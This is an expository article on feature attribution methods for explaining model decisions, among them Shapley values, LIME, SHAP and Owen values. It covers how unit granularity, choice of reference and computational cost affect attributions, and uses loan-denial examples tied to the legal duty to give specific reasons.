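# Granularity, cost and stability in explaining model decisions, and the legal duty to give specific reasons

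## What does it mean to attribute a decision to parts of the input?

A bank runs a loan application through a statistical model, which returns a high risk of default, and the bank refuses the loan. The application contained an income, a debt total, a length of employment, and perhaps a letter about a missed payment. The applicant wants to know which part of it caused the refusal, and US law requires the bank to give specific reasons. Anyone can find those reasons by reading the model if it is a short points table, but not if it is an ensemble of hundreds of decision trees or a large neural network. The bank then needs another way to trace the decision to parts of the application.

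Attribution is one of the most widely used ways to explain a model's decision. An attribution gives each part of the input a score that measures how much it contributed to the model's output. For a loan decision, the scores might be debt +3, short employment +2 and income −1. Each attribution explains a single decision. A high score for debt means that debt had a large effect on this model's output, but it isn't evidence that debt makes people default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, found this misreading in published applied work.

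Many of these methods remove part of the input, run the model again, and measure what changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) traced 26 existing methods to this idea in *Explaining by Removing*. By their account, the methods differ in how they remove a part, which output they track, and how they combine the results into one score per part. These choices are independent, and the paper recombines them to create more than 60 new methods. Each run of the model on one version of the input is a query, and the number of queries is the usual measure of how much computation an explanation needs.

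### Which output, and which parts

A credit model usually produces either a probability of default *p* or its log-odds, log(*p*/(1−*p*)), an unbounded scale on which pieces of evidence add up. Both scales rank applicants in the same order, but the choice between them can reverse which variable an explanation ranks as more important. *How a squashing function can effect feature importance*, a page in the documentation of the attribution library SHAP, shows this with a toy model. Variable A adds 1 to the log-odds when it is above 0, and variable B adds 100 when it is above 1.5. For an input where both equal 0, neither amount is added, and the log-odds scores are −0.51 for A and −6.0 for B. Scored in probability, A gets −0.11 and B gets −0.03. The missing 100 dominates in log-odds, but a probability cannot go above 1, so nearly all of the 100 would have no effect on that scale and A gets the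 larger score.

Language models add a difficulty, because their output is text and an attribution needs a number. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use the word "scalarizer" for any function that turns the text into one. If the model's developer exposes its probabilities, the natural scalarizer is the average log probability of the original answer, given an altered input *x*:

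$$\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\,x)$$

Here the answer consists of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_\ell$, which are the words or word fragments that a language model processes as single items. If altering part of the input makes the original answer much less likely, that part was important to the answer. Several closed models don't provide these probabilities, but one can instead have the model answer the altered input and measure how similar the new answer is to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some of these similarity measures produce explanations close to the ones from log probabilities, though how close depends on the model and the task.

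Averaging over the answer also keeps the explanation short enough to read. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a post in the Mindful Modeler newsletter, gives the example of an eight-token question with a six-token answer, for which explaining each output token separately yields 48 scores.

Units are the parts of the input that receive scores. In a table of applicant data, a unit can be one variable or a group of related ones. In text, it can be a token, word, phrase, sentence or paragraph. Granularity is the size of the units, from coarse (few large ones) to fine (many small ones). The model does not fix the granularity, so the analyst can choose it. To treat several tokens as one unit, the analyst switches them on and off together, as Mindful Modeler illustrates with "Palm Coast", three tokens that make one place name. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use a grammar parser to cut documents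 into sentences, phrases and words, and they let the user exclude punctuation or a prompt's boilerplate from scoring. Scores for tokens, words and groups of variables are not directly comparable, so Sarpong and Commey put the definition of the units near the top of their checklist of what any attribution study should report.

### What it means to remove a part

Few models can run with a value such as income left blank, so "removing" a unit nearly always means replacing it with something else, called the reference. For a number, the reference might be zero, the population average, or values drawn from other applicants' files. For text, it might be a mask symbol, another word of the same kind, or nothing, if the analyst deletes the unit.

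An attribution compares the decision with a reference, and changing the reference can change the attribution. Sarpong and Commey give a minimal case in which a model multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, so that the output is 1. Each input gets half the credit if the reference is (0, 0). The second input gets all of it if the reference is (1, 0), because only that input differs from its actual value, and neither answer is an error. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* uses a model that predicts the sex of penguins and gives one bird a low probability of being female. Most of the bird's measurements point towards male when it is compared with penguins of all species, but the reason is its body weight when it is compared with others of its own species. A lender similarly has to choose whether to compare a refused applicant with everyone who applied or only with the people it approved.

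Replacement also produces unrealistic combinations of inputs. For example, replacing only an applicant's income with someone else's may create a person who earns very little but has a very large mortgage. The training data probably included no one like this, yet the model's output for that person counts toward the attribution score.

### From outputs to scores

Let *N* be the full set of *n* units, and let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when the units in *S* keep their actual values and the reference replaces the others. Then *v*(*N*) is the actual output, and *v*(∅) is the output for the reference alone.

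Suppose an application has two adverse factors, A (heavy debt) and B (a recent missed payment), and the model produces a denial score. The score is 0 with neither factor, 2 with A alone, 1 with B alone, and 5 with both. Together the factors add 2 points more than the sum of their separate effects (5 − 2 − 1 = 2). An effect that factors have only in combination is called an interaction, and the methods below give different results because they handle those 2 points differently.

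Leave-one-out is the obvious thing to try. Remove one unit, keep all the others, and record the drop:

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

Removing A lowers the denial score from 5 to 1, so A gets 4. Removing B lowers it from 5 to 2, so B gets 3. These scores sum to 7, more than the denial score of 5, because removing either factor also removes their interaction, so leave-one-out counts it twice. Leave-one-out undercounts redundant factors. If either factor alone were enough to produce a score of 5, removing just one would change nothing, and both would get 0 even though they explain the refusal.

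The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members, avoids both problems by looking at more than the last step. *Shapley Values* pictures the units entering a room in random order. Each newcomer changes the output by some amount, and a unit's Shapley value is the average change it brings over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

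The term in brackets is the change from adding unit *i* to the units in *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly those units come before *i*. With two factors, A and B, there are two orders. A adds 2 if it comes first and 5 − 1 = 4 if it comes after B, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. B adds 1 if it comes first and 5 − 2 = 3 if it comes second, so its value is 2.

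These sum to 5, and that is no accident. In any single order the changes add up to the whole distance from the reference output to the actual one, so their averages do too:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = v(N)-v(\varnothing)$$

This is the additivity property, usually called "efficiency", "completeness" or "local accuracy" in the technical literature. It lets readers treat each score as part of the difference between the model's output and the reference output. In the textbook's example, a model values a flat at €300,000 when the average is €310,000. The nearby park contributes +€30,000, the floor area +€10,000, the storey nothing and a ban on cats −€50,000, which add up to the difference of −€10,000. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that has this property and also treats interchangeable units alike, gives nothing to units that never change the output, and adds each unit's scores when two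 games are added together. The theorem takes *v* as given, though, so it does not settle which output or reference to use.

A unit's Shapley value can differ from the change in score when that unit is removed. In the example, debt has a Shapley value of 3, but removing it lowers the denial score by 4. According to the chapter, Shapley values also cannot support statements such as "€300 more income would raise the score by 5 points", which is what a refused applicant would most like to hear. The number of queries needed to compute exact values doubles with each added unit.

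LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, takes a statistical approach. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate many versions of the input with random units masked, and query the model on each. They give more weight to versions that resemble the original, and then fit the simplest possible model, a weighted sum, to the results. If $z_i$ is 1 when unit *i* is present and 0 when it is masked, LIME looks for the weights *w* that minimise

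$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\Bigl[v(z)-w_0-\sum_i w_i z_i\Bigr]^2+\Omega(w)$$

where π(*z*) is the weight for closeness to the original and Ω is a penalty that keeps the explanation short, for instance by capping the number of words in it. The fitted $w_i$ are the scores. In one of their tests, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right 94% of the time on held-out data. LIME's top words for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", debris from message headers with no bearing on religion. Accuracy figures alone would never have exposed that.

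A weighted sum has no term for interactions, so LIME cannot match all four outputs in the two-factor example. The weight given to each version of the file determines how the error is spread across the versions. Suppose LIME fits its sum to all four versions, with no penalty, and halves a version's weight for each factor removed. A then scores 3.33 and B scores 2.33. With equal weights the scores would be 3 and 2, the same as the Shapley values, though this match does not hold in general for more than two units. As the weight concentrates on versions close to the actual file, LIME's scores approach the leave-one-out scores.

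| Method | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| LIME, weight halving per factor removed | 3.33 | 2.33 | 5.67 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 2 | 5 |

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the name most practitioners know, and people often take it for a fourth method. It is a family of methods for computing or estimating Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME's regression would return Shapley values if one dropped the penalty and replaced LIME's rule-of-thumb weights with

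$$\pi(z)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

where |*z*| is the number of units present. The formula is infinite when all units are present or none are, which forces the fit to pass exactly through the actual output and the reference output. That is additivity again. In the example it leaves A + B = 5, the outputs for A alone and B alone then settle the difference between them at 1, and the scores come out at 3 and 2. This version, Kernel SHAP, works on any model. Other members of the family exploit the structure of particular models, such as Tree SHAP for ensembles of decision trees. Kernel SHAP is exact only if it queries every combination of units, and in practice it samples.

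### Faithfulness and stability

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have one without the other. A program that has learned to imitate human-written justifications can produce very plausible explanations with no guarantee that they are faithful. The paper describes this combination as possibly the worst case when explanations have legal consequences.

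Researchers have no known correct scores to compare against, so they test faithfulness indirectly. A common test removes some of the inputs and compares the actual change in output with the change the scores predict. The results depend on which inputs are removed, as the two-factor example shows. Leave-one-out scores exactly predict the effect of removing A or B alone, but they predict a drop of 7 for removing both, when the actual drop is 5. Shapley values correctly predict the drop when both are removed, but are wrong for A alone and for B alone.

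Stability is how little an explanation changes when it is recomputed, or when the input or the model changes slightly. Methods that use random sampling can give different explanations even for the same input and model. Ribeiro and colleagues judged LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise". Three years later, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

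Neither accuracy nor repeatability guarantees the other. An estimate of the Shapley value averaged over a few random orders is unbiased but still differs between runs. Guided backpropagation, which traces an image classifier's output back to the pixels, involves no sampling, so it returns the same picture every time. But Sarpong and Commey recount that when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, the pictures looked much the same, so they had little to do with what the model had learned.

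The size of the units affects how specific and stable the scores are, and how much computation they require. With a few large units, such as the paragraphs of an applicant's letter, exact scores take little computation and sampling is often unnecessary, but a high score for a paragraph does not show which sentence or figure in it mattered. With many small units, the scores could identify the exact word, but exact values usually take too much computation, and estimates can change from run to run. *Tokengeist* (2026), a study of how to trace an AI agent's outputs to earlier parts of a conversation, compared sentences with words under three attribution methods. Sentences worked best for two of them, partly because a single function word that receives a lot of the model's attention can dominate a word-sized unit, while a sentence averages it out. For the third, splitting into words required so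 many more runs of the model that the paper calls it impractical at scale. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) also scores sentences instead of "noisy tokens". This is a reasonable trade-off if a sentence is specific enough for whoever has to act on the explanation, but not if the sentence lists four debts and only one of them caused the rejection.

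## What is lost and gained when the parts are larger?

The most familiar drawback of large units is that when a sentence lists four debts, its score doesn't show which one mattered. Large units can also hide an adverse item altogether, and scores at one level of detail can contradict scores at another. But large units need far fewer queries, and a sentence, unlike a comma, usually means something on its own.

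### Finding the item inside the sentence

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users divide the text into units themselves. In its worked example, a language model has to decide whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who loves steak but refuses raw meat. The model correctly answers no. Scoring whole sentences identifies the two relevant ones, but doesn't show whether the model used the fact that tartare is the *only* dish, without which the answer makes little sense. When the user makes phrases such as "signature and only dish" separate units, those phrases receive high scores and the explanation's fidelity score rises from 0.77 to 0.96.

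The fidelity score measures how fast the model's answer changes per word as units are removed or added back in order of importance. A whole sentence scores worse because it includes filler words. Boyle and colleagues concede that the method is somewhat circular, since both the explanation and its test depend on removing text.

Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, measured the same loss on many more texts. They deleted either tokens or sentences, highest score first, until a text classifier changed its answer. When the language model BERT classified film reviews, they had to delete an average of 15% of the text by token and 61% by sentence. The gap was smaller for medical abstracts (25% against 55%) and Wikipedia articles (38% against 57%). One likely reason for the gap is that influential words are spread throughout a review, so many sentences must be deleted before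 the answer changes.

### Items that cancel

Suppose a model adds up points towards denial, and an applicant's letter has two sentences. The first is "I missed three payments last year, but I have since inherited $60,000." The missed payments add 3 points and the inheritance subtracts 3, so the sentence scores 0. The second is "I started my current job in March," which adds 1 point. Anyone reading only the sentence scores would conclude that the new job was the problem and would learn nothing about the missed payments, which added three times as many points.

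The score of 0 is correct because deleting the first sentence would leave the denial score unchanged, and more queries would only confirm it. To find the missed payments, the analyst has to score smaller units. Some methods save computation by scoring whole sentences and then looking inside only the top scorers, but they would also miss the payments because the first sentence would not be a top scorer. A score of 0 for a large unit can mean that nothing in it matters, or that several things in it matter a great deal and offset each other. Such offsetting can easily happen in sentences with a "but" in the middle, since people tend to put the bad news and the mitigating fact side by side.

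### When the levels disagree

In the letter, each sentence's score is the sum of the scores of its items. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, prove that a group's Shapley value is likewise the sum of its members' values if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent. They need independence because they fill in missing variables with values that fit the known ones, so one group can carry information about another. Otherwise, scoring a group directly generally gives a different result from adding up its members' scores.

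For example, suppose a model recognises a name only when all three of its tokens are present, and recognising it adds 1 to the denial score. If the tokens are added one at a time, the last one raises the score by the full 1. Each token is last in a third of all orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If we treat the first two tokens as one unit, that unit and the third token are each last in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. The first two tokens' combined credit falls from 2/3 to 1/2, although neither the model nor the text has changed.

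In *Why Groups Matter*, Chen, Chen and Ye (2024) argue for scoring such groups directly, because sums of small scores can depend on how the data are divided into variables. Their example is a credit model with three variables: the number of payments under three months late, the number over three months late, and an unrelated variable. The applicant has none of the first kind of late payment and 40 of the second. The numbers are so large that either the late payments or the unrelated variable alone would push the output from almost 0 to almost 1, so each gets a score of about 1/2.

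Suppose the lender instead records the *total* number of late payments and the number over three months late. The facts are the same, and the model can be rewritten to give the same output for every applicant. But now any of the three variables alone is enough to push the output to 1, so each scores about 1/3, and the two late-payment scores add up to 2/3. (The calculation includes an impossible file with 40 payments over three months late but a total of 0 late payments.) Scoring the late payments as a single unit gives 1/2 under both systems. Chen and colleagues prove that a group's directly computed score stays the same under any reversible linear recoding like this one.

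### The Owen value

A lender may want scores for both groups of features and individual features, and want them to agree. The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, provides such scores. *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes it as applying Shapley's rule twice, first to divide the total among the groups and then to divide each group's share among its members. Members' scores therefore add up to their group's score. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) uses this property to score events in a network and then the features of each event.

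One can also compute it in a single step. Let *L* be the set of groups, and let unit *j* belong to group $B_i$. Then

$$\Omega_j=\sum_{T\subseteq L\setminus\{i\}}\;\sum_{S\subseteq B_i\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(|L|-|T|-1)!}{|L|!}\cdot\frac{|S|!\,(|B_i|-|S|-1)!}{|B_i|!}\,\bigl[v(Q\cup S\cup\{j\})-v(Q\cup S)\bigr]$$

Here *T* is the set of other groups already present, *Q* contains all their units, and *S* contains the members of *j*'s own group already present. The formula is the Shapley average taken only over orders in which the members of each group enter together. With three tokens and the first two grouped, four of the six orders qualify: 1-2-3, 2-1-3, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1. Token 3 enters last in two of them, and tokens 1 and 2 enter last in one each.

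| Calculation | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Tokens 1 and 2 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, three separate tokens | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Shapley value, first two grouped | – | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Owen value, first two grouped | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The levels now agree, but token 3 gets twice as much credit as either of the other tokens, even though all three play exactly the same role in the model. This happens only because the analyst put the other two in a group. In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) found that the Owen value's usefulness depends critically on how the analyst draws the groups. They also found that several standard ways of dividing images into regions violate the consistency properties they wanted.

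The Owen value also needs fewer queries, because it uses only combinations that split at most one group. *ShapBPT* (2026) makes the same point about its hierarchical version. With 20 tokens in four groups of five, the Owen value needs 976 combinations instead of 1,048,576.

Owen values do not prevent cancellation. In the letter with the inheritance, they are +3, −3 and +1, the same as the Shapley values. They add up correctly to sentence scores of 0 and +1, but someone who sees only the sentence scores still can't tell that the 0 is the sum of +3 and −3.

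### What larger units buy

In theory, grouping variables greatly reduces computation. Jullum and colleagues give the example of 50 variables in 5 groups, where the sum for each Shapley value has 16 terms instead of 2<sup>49</sup>.

Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the saving in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*. Their method, FeatureSHAP, uses a language model to split a programming request into meaningful units, such as the task description and the individual requirements. They compared it on 400 requests with TokenSHAP, which estimates a score for every token. FeatureSHAP needed about 7 queries per explanation and TokenSHAP about 142. With GPT-4.1 nano as the model under study, FeatureSHAP took about 15 seconds on average and cost about $0.002, while TokenSHAP took about 51 seconds and cost about $0.015. Both methods gave only rough estimates,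 since exact scores for even five units take 32 queries.

Larger units also make some scores easier to interpret. Language models often split words and numbers, so the tokens of "$14,250" might include a "14", a comma and a "250". An applicant can learn nothing from a score for "250". Zafar and colleagues give the example of "ailments", which BERT splits into three fragments. They merged such fragments back into whole words before showing people the highlights.

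"Not" is a harder case, because it is a whole word and often an important one. Deleting it from "I have not missed a payment" turns a point in the applicant's favour into an admission. The resulting score measures the effect of reversing the claim, but the applicant presumably wants to know the effect of making it. Deleting the whole sentence comes much closer to measuring that effect.

Small units can also make an important cause look unimportant. Jullum and colleagues note that when variables are highly dependent on one another, their joint contribution is spread over many small Shapley values and is easy to miss. Scoring the variables as a group shows that contribution as a single value.

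Using fewer units also makes the estimates more stable. Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP ten times on each text and compared the highest-scoring quarter of the units between runs. For every pairing of four models and three datasets, the top sentences overlapped more than the top tokens, by 12 to 67 percentage points. The average film review had ten sentences, which can be combined in only 1,024 ways, and the researchers allowed more than 2,000 samples, so there was little room for sampling error. But when they scored tokens first and added the scores up into sentences, the advantage disappeared, and in eight of the twelve pairings the sentences were less stable than the tokens. To get the benefit, one has to remove whole sentences during the calculation rather than group the token scores afterwards.

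Another of their comparisons overstates the advantage of sentences, because two short lists match far more easily than two long ones. They trained two copies of BERT in the same way from different random starting points and explained the same film reviews with both. The top quarter of sentences was identical in 53% of cases, and the top quarter of tokens never was. But in a review of ten sentences, the top quarter is only two or three sentences, compared with dozens of tokens. On the Wikipedia articles, which averaged 117 sentences, the tokens agreed better than the sentences for all four models.

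Vitale and colleagues tested accuracy by inserting a nonsensical sentence, for instance about zebras navigating caves by sonar, into a programming request. They kept only the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same, so the inserted sentence should score about 0, on a scale where all scores sum to 1. In code generation, FeatureSHAP gave it between 0.010 and 0.029 on average, depending on the model, while TokenSHAP's scores for its tokens added up to between 0.044 and 0.102. When the inserted sentence was a requirement from another request, a more realistic test, the ranges were 0.009 to 0.025 for FeatureSHAP and 0.067 to 0.107 for TokenSHAP.

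The test's design favours FeatureSHAP, though. The researchers selected cases where removing the whole sentence makes no difference, and FeatureSHAP removes it whole. TokenSHAP removes pieces, and half a sentence about zebras may well affect the output even when the full sentence does not. Some of TokenSHAP's apparent error could therefore be a real effect of broken text.

### Do people do better with larger units?

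Zafar and colleagues also ran an experiment in which paid annotators judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, or whether Wikipedia articles had a promotional tone. Some annotators saw plain text, some saw the highest-scoring words highlighted, and some saw the highest-scoring sentences highlighted. The highlights covered 10% of the text in both highlighted versions.

| Share of correct judgments | No highlights | Words | Sentences |
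|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2,150 judgments) | 87% | 80% | 84% |
| Wikipedia articles (1,950 judgments) | 62% | 61% | 65% |

Readers did better with highlighted sentences than with highlighted words on both tasks. The paper concludes that sentences are significantly more effective, but its statistics don't support that for accuracy. After correction for multiple comparisons, a difference needed a *p*-value below 0.017 to be significant, and the two gaps between sentences and words had *p*-values of 0.03 and 0.10. Each annotator judged 50 texts, so the 4,100 judgments came from only about 80 people. On the film reviews, readers did best with no highlights.

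People worked faster with sentences highlighted than with words, and the difference was clearer on the harder task. A set of 50 Wikipedia articles took them about 34 minutes with sentences highlighted and 52 with words, although individual times varied widely. The 2021 experiment used small classifiers that put texts into a few fixed categories. It tested whether highlights help people judge a text, not whether they help people find out why a model made a decision.

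In the CafGa study, ten people, six with machine learning experience, used the tool to build explanations from units they chose themselves. Four other people who work with AI then compared these with explanations from two automatic methods and picked the most helpful. They chose the human-made explanation 64% of the time, the multi-level method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues 28%, and PartitionSHAP, which builds its own hierarchy of groups, 8%. The human-made explanations did best on questions that require combining several facts, where the facts are often in separate clauses and a person can split the text between them.

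This study is small, with only four judges, and it can't separate the benefit of well-chosen units from the appeal of an explanation that a human has shaped. People who already know the right answer may draw the boundaries around the evidence they expect the model to use. That would make an explanation more plausible whether or not it was more faithful.

Vitale and colleagues surveyed 37 people, about half of them doctoral students and seven of them industry professionals. Each rated six FeatureSHAP explanations, and the median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. The participants never saw a token-level explanation, so the survey provides no evidence that larger units are better than smaller ones. They also could not see inside the model, so their faithfulness ratings reflect whether the highlighted parts matched their own idea of what mattered. In their comments,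 one participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but overlooked the others. Another suggested showing an overview first and letting the reader move to finer detail.

### Is finer always more precise?

*Tokengeist* tested three attribution methods on 122 statements from 20 conversations, half from each of two benchmarks. It compared the links each method found between turns of a conversation with a labelled map of those links. Two of the three methods did better with sentences. For the method that averages the model's attention weights, which indicate how much each token draws on earlier ones, sentences raised the accuracy of the links by 0.16 on one benchmark and 0.13 on the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

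AttnTrace, which repeatedly runs the model on random subsets of the context, consistently did better with words than with larger parts. On the benchmark with longer conversations, using words raised the accuracy of the links by 0.07 and the share of original sources found by 0.28. Smaller pieces gave the sampler finer control over what to include.

The sample is small, and other language models produced the labels. The scoring also evaluates only whole turns, giving each turn the score of its best sentence or word. The result shows which unit is better for finding the right turn, but not which is better for finding the right words within it. Still, words did not score best under all three methods, as they should have if finer units were always more precise.

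Smaller units let an explanation point to a smaller part of the input, and only they can reveal items whose effects cancel out within a larger unit. But the explanation is more precise only if the scores are accurate and the units are meaningful. Below the level of a phrase, many scores measure the effect of damaging the sentence, and when an effect depends on several tokens together, each token's score may be too small to notice.

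For the sentence with four debts, the best unit is probably a single debt, meaning the amount plus its creditor. That is smaller than a sentence and larger than a token, and no standard setting will produce it, so a person or a program has to draw the boundaries. A program may draw them differently from one run to the next. When Vitale and colleagues ran their splitter ten times on each request, the most common division accounted for 86% of the runs on average, but only 20% in the worst case. They acknowledge that a different division can lead to different scores.

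## Why is exact attribution to every token so expensive?

Splitting the sentence with four debts into one unit per debt adds only three units to the explanation, but computing exact Shapley values then takes eight times as many queries, because each extra unit doubles the number. Exact scores are feasible for a dozen paragraphs but not for a few hundred tokens, unless the model's structure allows a shortcut, as a decision tree's does. No one knows of such a shortcut for large language models.

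### Counting the queries

Each unit is either present or removed, so *n* units give $2^n$ versions of the input. The Shapley formula compares the output with and without unit *i* for every set of the other units. There are $2^{n-1}$ such sets and each contributes two outputs, which together cover all $2^n$ versions exactly once. Every output affects the score, and someone who can only query the model cannot infer one output from the others, so they have to query every version.

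A text of twenty sentences has 1,048,576 versions if each sentence can be either kept or removed, and querying the model on all of them takes about six days at half a second per query. For 300 tokens, there are about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> versions. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more sentences or tokens in the same time.

These figures are for a program that stores each output and reuses it, which keeps the number of queries to $2^n$. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that a program that scores each unit separately and stores nothing makes about $n \times 2^n$ queries, because it repeats the same queries for every unit. For 20 sentences, that is 21 million queries, which would take four months.

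The two obvious ways to save are to test only a few versions, as leave-one-out does, or to sample some of the orders in which the units can be added. At half a second per query, they compare as follows:

| Input | Leave-one-out | 100 random orders | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sentences | 21 queries, 11 seconds | 1,902 queries, 16 minutes | 1,048,576 queries, 6 days |
| 300 tokens | 301 queries, 2.5 minutes | 29,902 queries, 4 hours | 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> queries |

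Leave-one-out is cheap but undercounts redundant units, so if a letter mentions a missed payment twice, both mentions may score 0.

Sampling handles repeated mentions better, because in some orders the first mention is added before the second and gets the credit. The sampled scores also keep the additivity property, but they are estimates from 100 of about 3 × 10<sup>614</sup> possible orders, and another 100 orders would give somewhat different scores. Sampling works because each version of the text has little effect on a score. With 20 sentences, the output for a version containing ten of them has a weight of about one in 1.8 million in any sentence's score.

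The choice of reference can multiply all of these counts. If the analyst fills in a removed value from several other applicants' files and averages the results, each version takes several queries. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, had language models predict loan repayment from 21 variables, and used five reference points. Exact scores would have taken more than 10 million queries per applicant, so they sampled four orders instead. They estimated that this took about 440 queries, compared with about 2,205 for Kernel SHAP. The 440 may be too low, because it counts 22 versions per order, while the paper's rule for setting up the software allows about 42, which would bring the total to 840.

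### Models with a shortcut

The $2^n$ count applies when the analyst can query the model but not inspect it. If the analyst can see the model's inner workings, most of the versions may be unnecessary.

A linear model is the easiest case. It multiplies each variable $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. Replacing the reference value $r_i$ with the applicant's value always changes the output by the same amount, whatever the other variables are, so that amount is the Shapley value:

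$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

If each missed payment adds 2 points, and the applicant has three while the reference has one, the score for missed payments is 4, with no further queries needed.

Decision trees take more work to explain, but they also avoid the exponential count. Suppose one leaf of a tree adds 6 points to the denial score of anyone with heavy debt, a recent missed payment and less than a year in their job. The applicant meets all three conditions and the reference meets only the last. A mixture of the two files reaches the leaf exactly when the debt and the missed payment both come from the applicant. Those two variables get 3 points each from this leaf, and length of employment gets nothing.

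A similar small calculation works for every leaf, and an ensemble's scores are the sums over its leaves. An ensemble of 500 trees with 32 leaves each needs 16,000 of these calculations per reference, whereas enumeration would need about 10<sup>15</sup> queries for an application with 50 variables. TreeSHAP, the fast algorithm for tree ensembles that many lenders' software can run, uses this kind of structure.

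### What complexity theory proves

Logistic regression, one of the simplest models in credit scoring, computes the log-odds of default as a weighted sum and converts them into a probability. Exact SHAP scores are easy to compute for the log-odds because the log-odds are linear. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that computing them for the probability can be intractable.

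The result holds even when all the variables are statistically independent. Shapley values sum to the model's output minus its average output, so a fast way to compute them would also give a fast way to compute the average. For logistic regression, that would in turn give a fast way to count how many ways a list of numbers can split into two groups with equal sums. This counting problem is "#P-hard", meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. No known method avoids exponential growth on all such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

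Van den Broeck and colleagues also proved the converse, that when the variables are independent, the scores are essentially no harder to compute than the model's average output. This is why the scores are easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees, whose average outputs are easy to calculate.

When variables depend on one another, as real ones usually do, the difficulty also depends on the removal rule. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three such rules. The simplest replaces removed values with those of one fixed reference. The "interventional" rule averages over many references and ignores whether their values fit the ones that remain. The "conditional" rule averages only over cases that match the remaining values. For example, if the applicant's large mortgage stays in the file, the conditional rule fills in the income from people with equally large mortgages.

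*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) gives results for many of the combinations of model and rule. The table combines these with results from Van den Broeck and colleagues, for references that come from a dataset. "Fast" means that computing time grows only polynomially, and "hard" means that no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

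| What the analyst explains | One fixed reference | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, a decision tree, or the summed score of a tree ensemble | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| The final class chosen by a tree ensemble | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| A neural network with sigmoid units | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The first two rows matter to lenders because they can describe the same ensemble. Explaining the ensemble's summed score is fast, but explaining the yes-or-no decision based on that score can be intractable. A lender that wants exact values therefore has good reason to explain the score rather than the decision.

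As the last column shows, TreeSHAP gives exact values under the interventional removal rule but not under the conditional one. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that computing exact values under the conditional rule is hard on a dataset, even for a model that returns the value of one variable. They concluded that no repair could make TreeSHAP, as its developers had described it, compute these values in polynomial time. Marzouk and colleagues list TreeSHAP as a fast method because they treat it as using the interventional rule. They also prove that fast exact methods for trees exist not only for datasets but also for references drawn from hidden Markov models, which can represent dependence between variables.

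For neural networks, exact scores can be hard to compute even under the simplest rule. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) studied binarized networks, in which every weight and internal signal is either −1 or +1, to find which feature of a network's shape causes the difficulty. Exact scores were hard to compute even with one hidden layer, but tractable for deep networks with narrow layers. Their method's running time grows exponentially with layer width, so it would be of little use for a language model with layers thousands of units wide, even if the model's weights were binary.

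Hardness proofs concern the worst case, and a particular network can be much easier. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact in an algorithm that starts with all versions of the input and calculates a range that must contain the network's output on every one of them. If the range is too wide, the algorithm divides the versions into those that include a certain unit and those that don't, and repeats the calculation for each group. Once the range for a group is narrow enough, the algorithm doesn't need to check the versions in that group one by one.

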